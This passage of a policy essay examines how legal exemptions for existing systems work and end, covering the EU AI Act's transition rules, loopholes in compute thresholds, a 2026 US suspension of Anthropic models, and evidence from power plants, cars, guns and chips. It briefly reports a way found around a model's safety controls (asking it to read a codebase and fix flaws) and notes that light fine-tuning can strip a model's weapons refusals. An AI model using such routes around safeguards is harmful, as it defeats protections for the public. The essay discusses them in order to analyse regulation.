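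| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in products under EU safety law, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates, according to type | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
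| AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial |

The article does not exempt older systems from the act's bans. These include a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the extra time for systems that generate content did not extend to other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people.

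The biggest change concerns the exemption for high-risk systems. Before the amendment, a system qualified only if it was on the market by 2 August 2026. The cutoff is now the date on which the high-risk duties begin, which the amendment postponed. A company that releases a hiring tool in January 2027 can therefore sell it indefinitely without meeting the full requirements that would previously have applied, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

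The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that would check compliance. These are good reasons to give companies more time, but not to permanently exempt every hiring tool released in the extra 16 months, because the standards will help the maker of a 2027 tool as much as the maker of a 2028 one. The EU could have postponed the duties without moving the cut-off date, or given exempt systems a final deadline, as it did for those that public authorities use.

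For public authorities, the later start has shortened the transition. The final deadline is still 2 August 2030, so a hiring tool that a government department starts using just before December 2027 has about two years and eight months to comply. Under the original dates, the equivalent period was four years.

### Later copies and significant changes

The Omnibus clarifies that a copy of a system sold after the cut-off date can still count as existing, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If at least one unit of a given type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before that date, later units of the same type are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A company could therefore sell one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027 and another 10,000 unchanged copies in 2030 under the same exemption.

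The clarification is in a recital, one of the numbered reasons at the start of the law, and Article 111 itself does not mention units. Recitals are not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

Exempting later copies spares sellers from maintaining two versions of the same product, but it fits badly with Shavell's test. Redesigning software costs about the same however many copies the company sells, while the harm it prevents grows with the number of users. If a redesign costs $1 million and prevents $100 of expected harm per copy, it becomes worthwhile at 10,000 copies, but the EU's exemption continues past that point.

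The exemption for high-risk systems ends when the design changes significantly. The act does not define a "significant" change, although one of its original recitals equates it with a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the act's requirements) and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, so there may be no list of planned changes to check a new change against.

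Many high-risk systems also rely on a general-purpose model from another company. A hiring tool, for example, might send each application to a cloud model for scoring. If the model's developer replaces it with a more capable version, the tool may rank candidates differently even though the tool's maker has changed nothing. It is unclear whether that would end the tool's exemption, but it probably should if the rankings change much, because the effect on job applicants is the same whoever made the change.

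### Older general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, Article 111 postpones the duties by two years instead of waiving them. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, so the postponement covers perhaps a few dozen models that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. Because companies replace their leading models quickly, many of these will be out of use by August 2027 and will in practice have been exempt.

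The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 soften the deadline further. A provider does not have to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn data, if it cannot apply the act's copyright measures to past training. It can also leave gaps in its summary of the training data if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover. In each case the provider must disclose and justify the gap. This roughly fits Shavell's test, since retraining is very expensive and disclosing what is missing costs little. But the guidelines also reward companies that kept poor records, as Kaplow would have predicted.

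The guidelines also treat anything a developer does to its own model after the main pre-training run as a continuation of the same model. A company that released a model in June 2025 and gave it a large amount of reinforcement learning in 2026 could therefore argue that it still has until August 2027 to comply. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from that kind of training, so this reading could postpone duties for a model far more capable than the one on the market at the cut-off date.

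### Why a change should end an exemption

Shavell gives a reason for ending an exemption when a change is made, even if the change makes the product no more dangerous, because a new precaution may cost less to install at that point. Suppose an accident would cost $900,000, and a $22,000 precaution would cut its probability from 7 to 4 per cent, preventing $27,000 of expected harm. If a factory must shut down for the installation, at a further cost of $8,000, the total of $30,000 exceeds the harm prevented and the factory should stay exempt. If it is already closing for renovation and the further cost is only $1,000, the total is $23,000 and it should install the precaution.

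Likewise, a developer about to retrain a model can filter the data and keep proper records at little extra cost, whereas doing so for a finished model would require a separate training run.

Regulators usually can't see the extra cost, so they may use the amount spent on the change as a substitute. Shavell shows that this can give the wrong result. A factory could lose its exemption by building an expensive staff cafeteria that doesn't make a cleaner furnace easier to install. Another could keep its exemption after a cheap upgrade to its power plant, even though that was the ideal time to replace the furnace. Companies may also avoid useful changes to stay below the spending limit.

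A large amount of further training might teach a model to write better Icelandic, while a tiny amount might remove its refusals to help with weapons. A trigger based on compute would treat the Icelandic model as new but not the dangerous one. It could also discourage safety training if that counted towards the limit. A law should therefore let developers fix safety flaws without losing an exemption, provided they report the change and test the result.

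### Two ways of counting a change

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties as a provider are limited to the modification. The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a company that adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a new provider, while one that adds 5 × 10^24 does not.

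California counts the compute used for a model's original training together with any compute the developer later uses for further training or other material modifications. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the state's threshold of 10^26.

| Original model | Change | Share of original | Another company becomes a provider under the one-third guideline | The original developer crosses 10^26 in California |
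|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 | 17% | No | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 22% | No | Yes |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 11% | No | Yes |

The Commission's guideline determines whether a company that changes a model becomes responsible for that change, while California's total is used to determine whether a model is large enough to regulate. The EU also needs a running total, because its own threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations applies to the cumulative compute used for training.

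A running total is better at catching gradual growth. Suppose a model starts at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and three companies modify it in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the training compute of the version it received. The total rises to 3.9, then 5.1, then 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the original. If each company compares its work only with the version it received, none becomes a provider.

California's rule can miss a model that two companies train in turn. The act covers a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. If one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, as in the earlier example, but neither company has used enough compute to be covered.

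The Commission's guideline also depends on the original model's training compute, which most developers keep secret. If the company making the change cannot know or estimate that total, the guidelines replace it with the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The change of 5 × 10^24 in the table would then make the company that made it a provider after all. A developer that doesn't publish its training compute can therefore subject companies that build on its model to a stricter limit.

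### Changes that both counts miss

Both rules cover fewer changes as training methods improve. Suppose an improvement takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training today, or 40 per cent of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. If better methods cut that to a third within a year, the same improvement will take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 13 per cent, and the developer who makes it will not become a provider. In California, the smaller addition is also less likely to push the model's total training compute past the 10^26 threshold.

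In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that raise a model's ability with little training compute, and propose a way to close the loophole each one creates. They wrote with the EU's act and the since-revoked US executive order in mind, before California passed its current act.

| Technique | How it works | Proposed repair |
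|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains a finished model further on selected data | Count the extra compute once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original total |
| Model reuse | The developer uses one model to help train another, as in distillation | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent |
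| Extra run-time compute | The model does more computation for each answer | Include compute used at run time |

The allowances convert actual compute into what the developer would have needed without the shortcut. A model distilled with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could count as up to 2 × 10^26, which would put it above California's threshold. If expansion saves a fraction s of the compute, the allowance divides the actual compute by 1 − s. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 6.3 × 10^25 if expansion saved 20 per cent, and as 2.1 × 10^26 if it saved 76 per cent, so the choice of estimate would decide whether California's act applied. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure these savings.

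The 15 per cent rule for fine-tuning looks too lenient. It rests on a finding that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain in general performance, about 2 per cent, once it uses 14.4 per cent of the original compute. But a model's danger often lies in one narrow skill, which fine-tuning can improve with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematics, with the original models. In every case fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute, so their rule would have counted none of it. California's running total includes even small additions. In the last row of the earlier table, the model crosses 10^26 under California's count but would stay at 9.5 × 10^25 under the 15 per cent rule.

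The allowance for model reuse has the opposite problem. Many developers now use some output from older models in training, and a full tenfold allowance would treat training on a few of those outputs the same as a thorough distillation. Counting the compute that went into the older model's contribution seems fairer, but it requires better records.

Extra run-time compute is the hardest of the four to count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that with 100 to 1,000 times more run-time compute than is most efficient, a model usually needs only about a hundredth of the training compute to perform as well. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more run-time compute could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. But users choose how much run-time compute to use, so the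 developer can't calculate one total in advance. A law could at least require tests at the highest setting the developer offers.

None of these repairs covers better software around an unchanged model, such as tools that let an exempt model browse the web or check its own work. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 partly addressed this by treating a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a derivative of that model, so the combination still fell under the bill. This would have helped only if the original model was already above the threshold.

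An earlier draft of the same bill, from May 2024, took a more promising approach, which Pistillo and Villalobos mention in a footnote. The draft also covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to match the general performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later removed this clause. It would have covered a model trained with less compute through distillation or expansion, and nobody would have had to estimate how much compute was saved. But developers would have had to predict performance before training, which they do imperfectly, and they could have disagreed about which benchmarks to use. The same standard would work better as a trigger for existing models, because a developer can test a changed model before releasing it.

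### Suspending a model after release

In June 2026, by contrast, the US government suspended two models that Anthropic had already released. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the suspension the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had offered to far fewer customers because of the model's hacking ability.

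*Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the US. The company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality, but kept its older models available.

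The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The company replied that the problems it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such methods, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

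On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

Nearly all the public detail about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified. If GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, as Anthropic claimed, suspending only Anthropic's models did little for security. But a quick suspension may have been sensible if the government knew of something worse. A regulator that discovers a serious danger in a released model should not have to wait for a deadline like the EU's in August 2027.

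The order is a poor model for that power, though. It gave Anthropic's customers no warning, and neither they nor the company could tell in advance which abilities would lead to a suspension. In Shavell's terms, much of the transition cost fell on users, who had to move their work to another model overnight. That cost would have been greater if Fable 5 had been on sale for a year instead of a few days. A law could allow equally fast action with less arbitrariness if it required written reasons, early court review and an automatic end date, and applied the same standard to any other model with the same ability.

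The government handled a new model more gently that month. It asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and the company first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked having the government choose his customers. The delay was far less disruptive than a suspension would have been, because most of those customers had not yet built anything on the model.

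## What exemptions do to old systems, and how they end

An exemption can lead people to keep old machines longer. When a strict rule makes new machines more expensive, exempt machines become more valuable, so their owners have more reason to repair them than to replace them. If new machines are also cleaner or safer, the rule can delay the improvement its drafters wanted.

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, traces this to how companies decide when to replace machines. A company runs a machine until the rising cost of upkeep equals the net revenue it brings in. A rule that makes new machines more expensive discourages companies from building them, which raises the price of the industry's products. Old machines then earn more, so their owners can afford the upkeep for longer.

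### A replacement calculation

Suppose a power company has an old boiler that costs $10 million to run this year and $1 million more each year as it wears out. A new boiler would cost $15 million a year, including loan payments. The company would switch after five years, when the two costs are equal. If a law requires pollution equipment on new boilers only, at $4 million a year, a new boiler would cost $19 million a year and the company would switch after nine years.

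The rule delays the switch by k / g years, where k is the yearly cost of complying and g is the yearly rise in the cost of keeping the old machine. If the cost of keeping the old boiler rose half as fast, the delay would be eight years instead of four.

Suppose the old boiler emits 10,000 tonnes of pollution a year, a new one without the equipment emits 6,000, and any boiler with it emits 1,000. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the equipment costs $6 million a year on an old boiler, because fitting it to a finished plant is harder.

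| Rule | Year of replacement | Emissions over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 140,000 tonnes |
| Equipment on new boilers only | 9 | 101,000 tonnes |
| Equipment on all boilers at once | 3 | 20,000 tonnes |

Even with the exemption, the law reduces pollution over 20 years. But between years 5 and 9 the old boiler emits 10,000 tonnes a year, when a new one would have emitted 6,000. As a result, total emissions stay higher than they would have been without the law until a little after year 12. A stricter standard for new boilers would lengthen the delay. Stavins expects the most harm where machines last a long time, new ones are much cleaner, and old ones get dirtier with age.

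### Power plants and "routine maintenance"

Economists have studied this effect most closely under the US Clean Air Act. From 1970 the act limited new power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and causes acid rain. It left existing plants to the states, which were usually more lenient. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires companies to get a permit before building a large source of pollution or making a major modification to one.

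The 1977 standards effectively required new coal plants to have a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates of $25 million to $150 million to install one on a 100-megawatt boiler, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run it.

According to Hsu (2006), Congress exempted existing plants for the usual reasons: their owners had relied on the earlier rules, and retrofitting was expensive. Lawmakers also expected the exemption to fade as plants retired after about 30 years of service. But more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues.

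Owners could have kept old plants running indefinitely by rebuilding them piece by piece, so Congress limited the exemption. A major modification that increased emissions brought an old plant under the rules for new ones, while routine maintenance did not. Owners and regulators then argued for decades about which work counted as routine maintenance.

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several old coal units went beyond routine maintenance, and a court largely agreed in 1990. But enforcement remained light until November 1999, when the government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. The government asked for scrubbers or immediate shutdown, and for penalties of up to $27,500 per violation per day. The companies replied that they had only replaced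 worn parts, such as steam tubes and turbine blades, as every plant must.

Detroit Edison's experience gives the companies' argument some support. In 2000 it wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would generate more electricity from the same coal. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, because a more efficient plant would probably run more and so emit more in total. Detroit Edison eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its earlier level.

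In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the matter by letting owners spend up to 20 per cent of a plant's value each year on replacing equipment without losing the exemption. At that rate, an owner could spend the plant's full value in five years. A federal appeals court struck down the rule because it violated the plain language of the Clean Air Act (Rankin, 2007, *Big Win for Environmentalists in New York v. EPA*).

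The EPA tried again in 2018, proposing to disregard changes to coal plants if they did not raise hourly emissions. An owner could then have refurbished a plant to run many more hours a year, and so pollute more, without triggering the rules. Legal Planet's *EPA’s Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms* (2019) criticised the proposal as effectively exempting polluting equipment at coal plants. The agency left the proposal out of the final rule.

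The Bush administration defended the looser test on environmental grounds, arguing that owners who did not fear losing their exemption would modernise their plants. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) accept that the policy would encourage some useful modernisation, but argue that it would also discourage some that would otherwise have happened. An owner who can cheaply refurbish an exempt plant has less reason to replace it with a clean one. They conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them either.

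A loose definition of maintenance keeps exempt plants running longer, while a strict one discourages repairs that would save fuel. Both problems come from the gap between the rules for old and new plants, so changing the definition seems only to trade one problem for the other.

### How much longer the plants lasted

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 private electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They used differences in how strictly the utilities were regulated to estimate how regulation affected the age of equipment. Regulation made equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of about a quarter, but the extra age had no statistically significant effect on emissions.

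One possible reason is that new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a slightly older plant was not necessarily dirtier. Stavins also cites an earlier study by Maloney and Brady, which concluded that retiring plants later did harm air quality.

In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modelled an owner who decides each year whether to replace a boiler, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. Replacing an exempt boiler ends the exemption. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87 per cent of which were exempt in 1985. He then simulated three changes in the law.

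| Simulated change in 1985 | Effect on replacement | Emissions by 1995, compared with the actual law |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for new boilers 10 per cent stricter | Fewer boilers replaced | 10 per cent lower |
| Standard for new boilers 10 per cent looser | About 50 more replaced at first | 4 per cent higher |
| No exemption for old boilers | About 350 more replaced in the first year | About 60 per cent lower |

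The stricter standard kept old boilers in service, as the theory predicts, yet emissions fell. Heutel explains that the replacements prevented in his model were mostly new coal boilers, which still emit a lot of sulphur dioxide, while owners kept replacing old boilers with ones that burn oil or gas. So keeping a dirty machine longer does little extra harm if its owner would otherwise have bought another fairly dirty one.

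The timing in the last row is less reliable, because no industry could replace 350 boilers in a year. Heutel also could not tell why some boilers of the same age were exempt and others were not, which may bias his estimate of how strongly owners respond. Still, the gap between the rows is so large that most of the pollution probably did come from leaving old boilers out of the rule, and adjusting the standard for new ones changed comparatively little.

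The modification test had a smaller effect than the industry claimed. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) examines whether owners neglected exempt plants for fear of losing the exemption. It compares coal plants without scrubbers, whose owners had a lot to lose, with plants that already had scrubbers. A 2006 draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, covers 329 plants and treats 1998 to 2002 as the years of heightened enforcement.

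In one version of the analysis, capital spending at the vulnerable plants fell by 6.1 per cent relative to the others during those years, but several other versions found no statistically significant drop. Fuel efficiency did not fall, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a loss of even 1 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with an industry council's claim that the rule was the greatest barrier to efficiency at existing plants.

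The newest study finds the largest effect on retirement. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, compared exempt boilers with boilers under New Source Review. They used a new database of state sulphur rules to separate the effect of those rules from that of the federal exemption. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies a drop from about 4 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, half of a group of boilers would retire within 17 years without the exemption and within 43 years with it.

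Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year. A scrubber costs money whenever it operates, so a company with both kinds of boiler saves money by running the exempt one more. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year, and they describe the calculation as rough and conservative.

The studies mostly agree that exemptions keep old plants in service. Their findings on pollution differ more, partly because they address different questions. Tightening a standard that exempts old plants may reduce emissions, as in Heutel's simulation, even if the same standard without the exemption would reduce them far more.

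### Cars and gun magazines

Cars wear out faster than power plants, so the effect should fade sooner. An owner scraps a broken car if the repair would cost more than it adds to the car's value. Suppose a car is worth $1,500 in working order and $200 as scrap. A $1,400 repair would add only $1,300, so the owner scraps the car. If strict rules make new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones, and the same car might be worth $1,700 in working order. The repair would then add $1,500, so the owner fixes the car and it stays on the road.

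Howard Gruenspecht (1982) estimated the size of this effect for the 1981 US limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides from new cars. He combined the extra cost of a new car with estimates of how prices affect new car sales and scrapping. According to Stavins, he found that the limits reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 per cent over five years. They also raised total carbon monoxide emissions by about 1 per cent over the first four years and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2 per cent, though nitrogen oxides fell from the start.

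By the sixth year, all three pollutants were below the levels expected without the limits. In 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5 per cent below its expected level and hydrocarbons were 15 per cent below theirs, so the exemption for old cars delayed the benefit but did not eliminate it.

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, later measured the same effect with more data. When used cars become 1 per cent more valuable, owners scrap about 0.7 per cent fewer of them. In their model of fuel economy standards, this reduced scrapping cancels 13 to 16 per cent of the expected fuel savings. Cars now last much longer, so the losses may have grown since Gruenspecht's study.

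Gun magazines can last for decades. In September 1994 the US banned the manufacture and sale of certain new semi-automatic weapons and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but existing ones remained legal to own and sell. The country already had about 25 million of these large magazines, and importers could bring in more if they were made before the ban.

Koper (2004), in *Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, partly by tracking the guns police recovered in several cities. Banned weapons became a smaller share of those guns, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. But in the four places with suitable data on magazines, the use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s. Koper attributed this to the enormous stock of exempt magazines and to imports.

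Such a stock shrinks slowly. If 2 per cent of 25 million magazines broke or disappeared each year, about 20 million would remain after ten years. Nearly 5 million imports, roughly the number that arrived by 2000, would replace the losses. The ban lasted only ten years, so it ended before the exempt stock could have shrunk much.

Koper expected the effects of renewing the ban to be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement", and the exemption was only one of his reasons. Criminals had rarely used the banned weapons even before 1994, and it was unclear how often an attacker needed more than ten shots. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the exemption kept large magazines in use, but weaker evidence about how many lives a ban without an exemption would have saved.

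### Five ways to end an exemption

A law can set a final date for an exemption. The Cato Institute warns that legislators will be tempted to extend it in return for political support. Exempt owners know who they are and how much they stand to lose, while the people who would benefit from ending the exemption are scattered. The 1994 gun law had a different flaw. Its end date, 13 September 2004, applied to the ban instead of the exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004).

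Fixed dates can hold, however. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Congress required new oil tankers to have double hulls and gave existing tankers without them retirement dates between 1995 and 2015, depending on their age, size and design. The dates held, probably because owners did not all face the same deadline and port authorities could easily identify a ship and turn it away.

A second approach is to make owners upgrade what they have. This is politically hard when there are many owners. Stavins cites California drivers, who in the 1960s successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution equipment to existing cars. The approach worked better for power plants. The lawsuits of 1999 led to settlements that required scrubbers, and in a 2007 settlement American Electric Power agreed to spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls.

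Congress also used tradable permits to cover old plants without telling each one what to install. From 1995 the dirtiest coal plants needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and from 2000 nearly all the others did too. Total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to less than 9 million in 2007. Stavins favours this approach because a permit costs the same for an old plant as for a new one.

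But permits did not remove the advantage of being exempt. At times they cost almost nothing, so an old plant could buy a few while a new one still had to run a scrubber. That may be why Bialek-Gregory and colleagues still found large effects long after permit trading began.

A law can also restrict the sale of exempt items. The US has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns since 1986, but they can still buy and sell guns registered before then. About 175,000 are in circulation, and they sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. At those prices, owners look after them, so the stock hardly shrinks. If owners could keep their guns but not sell or bequeath them, the exemption would end within a lifetime. Such a limit needs a register of owners, which the government had for machine guns but not for magazines.

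Governments can buy exempt items instead. Australia banned many semi-automatic rifles and shotguns in 1996 and bought back about 650,000 guns over the following year. Owners had to hand in the banned guns, and the government paid them roughly market value, which softened the opposition. A voluntary offer mainly attracts things that are worth less to their owners than the payment, but it can still be useful for old cars. Gruenspecht calculated that adding a $250 payment for scrapping a 15-year-old car would have produced cleaner air than the new-car limits alone.

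The last approach lets existing equipment stay in use but restricts the supplies it needs to run. Millions of American air conditioners used HCFC-22, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. From 2010, companies could no longer produce or import it for new equipment, but they could still supply shrinking amounts for servicing older units. In 2020, all production and imports ended. Owners can still run an old air conditioner, but if it leaks, a technician has to refill it with recovered HCFC-22 or convert it to another refrigerant. Many owners choose to replace the unit instead.

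This worked because old units leak, a small number of companies made or imported the refrigerant, and good alternatives were on sale. Nobody had to inspect private homes, and owners had ten years' notice, enough for many units to wear out anyway. One substantial loophole let manufacturers keep selling outdoor units without refrigerant as replacement parts, which technicians then filled with HCFC-22 on site, so for several years the exemption covered equipment that was largely new.

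### Hosted AI models

Developers usually withdraw hosted models, which run only on servers they control, within about two years:

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, for developers | February 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months |
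| GPT-4, in ChatGPT | March 2023 | April 2025 | 25 months |

The dates are only a sample, and developers could keep using GPT-4 after it left ChatGPT. The dates still show how quickly better models displace older ones. In the replacement formula, g is large even though the model never deteriorates, because each month its competitors improve and it occupies chips that could run a better model.

Suppose a company keeps an old model, and the business it loses each year by doing so grows by $100 million annually. A testing duty that adds $10 million a year to the cost of a new model would then delay replacement by about five weeks, and one that adds $100 million a year would delay it by a year. Light duties on new models should therefore barely delay the replacement of exempt ones, but a slow or expensive licence might delay it a lot.

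Developers can also reverse a withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users complained. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. An exemption for hosted models shrinks by itself only if it covers a single version and ends when the developer withdraws that version. Otherwise a company could bring back an old model under the old terms and give it better tools.

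### AI chips

Chips wear out, though more slowly than the pace of new releases suggests. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips for 54 days, Meta recorded roughly 200 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory, equivalent to about 8 per cent of the chips a year. Some of the affected chips probably worked again after a reset or repair, so the share that fails permanently may be lower.

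Companies estimate in their accounts that servers will be worth using for five or six years. In 2025 Meta was spreading the cost of its servers over five and a half years and Alphabet over six, while Amazon had cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. Some chips stay in use longer; Microsoft, for example, rented out machines with NVIDIA's V100 until September 2025, about eight years after the chip's launch.

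A rule that made new chips more expensive would keep exempt older chips in use for longer. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a rule that added 30 per cent to the cost of using a new chip would offset about one year of improvement, and one that doubled the cost would offset 2.6 years. Owners would delay replacing exempt chips by roughly that long, unless they were short of electricity, which newer chips use more efficiently.

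The number of exempt chips would still fall, but algorithmic progress would make each surviving chip more useful. The table follows 1,000 exempt chips, assuming that 8 per cent fail and algorithms improve threefold each year.

| Years after the cut-off date | Chips still working | Number of chips needed at the start to do the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 920 | 2,760 |
| 2 | 846 | about 7,600 |
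| 3 | 779 | about 21,000 |
| 5 | 659 | about 160,000 |

An exemption for existing chips shrinks by itself if the rule counts chips, because half of the exempted stock is gone in about eight years. But the exemption grows if the rule is meant to prevent a dangerous capability. A cap on training that exempted chips already in private hands would become less effective every year, even if nobody bought another chip.

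Chips suit the approach used for HCFC-22 because they need cooling, spare parts, networking equipment and software, much of it from a few companies. NVIDIA dropped the V100 from its main programming toolkit in August 2025, which makes it harder to run new software on the chip, although older versions of the toolkit still work. A government could require suppliers to stop servicing exempt chips after a certain date unless the owner had registered them. That would put pressure on a large data centre, but much less on someone with a dozen chips and some spare parts.

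### Open weights

A published model does not wear out, and keeping a copy costs almost nothing. Most people will move to newer models, as they do with hosted ones, but someone who wants an old model because it lacks safeguards can keep it indefinitely.

Users can make an old open model more capable with fine-tuning, better tools and longer reasoning, all of which will keep improving after the cut-off date. The model may therefore be more dangerous three years after its release than on the first day, unlike a boiler, which loses efficiency as it ages. Better defences can offset some of the added danger from hacking, but much less of it from biological weapons.

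None of the usual ways to end an exemption works well once people have their own copies of an AI model. A final date or a duty to add safeguards binds the developer but not the people who have copies. Limits on transfer are hard to enforce when anyone can copy the model file, and a buy-back would pay people for something they could secretly keep.

Restricting the supply of chips would have some effect, because a large model still needs several powerful ones to run. Cloud companies could also refuse to host the model, which would stop many users who don't own such chips. But the same chips run thousands of harmless programs, so a government could not phase them out as it did a refrigerant. An exemption for open weights does not shrink by itself, so a legislature should treat it as permanent from the day it takes effect.
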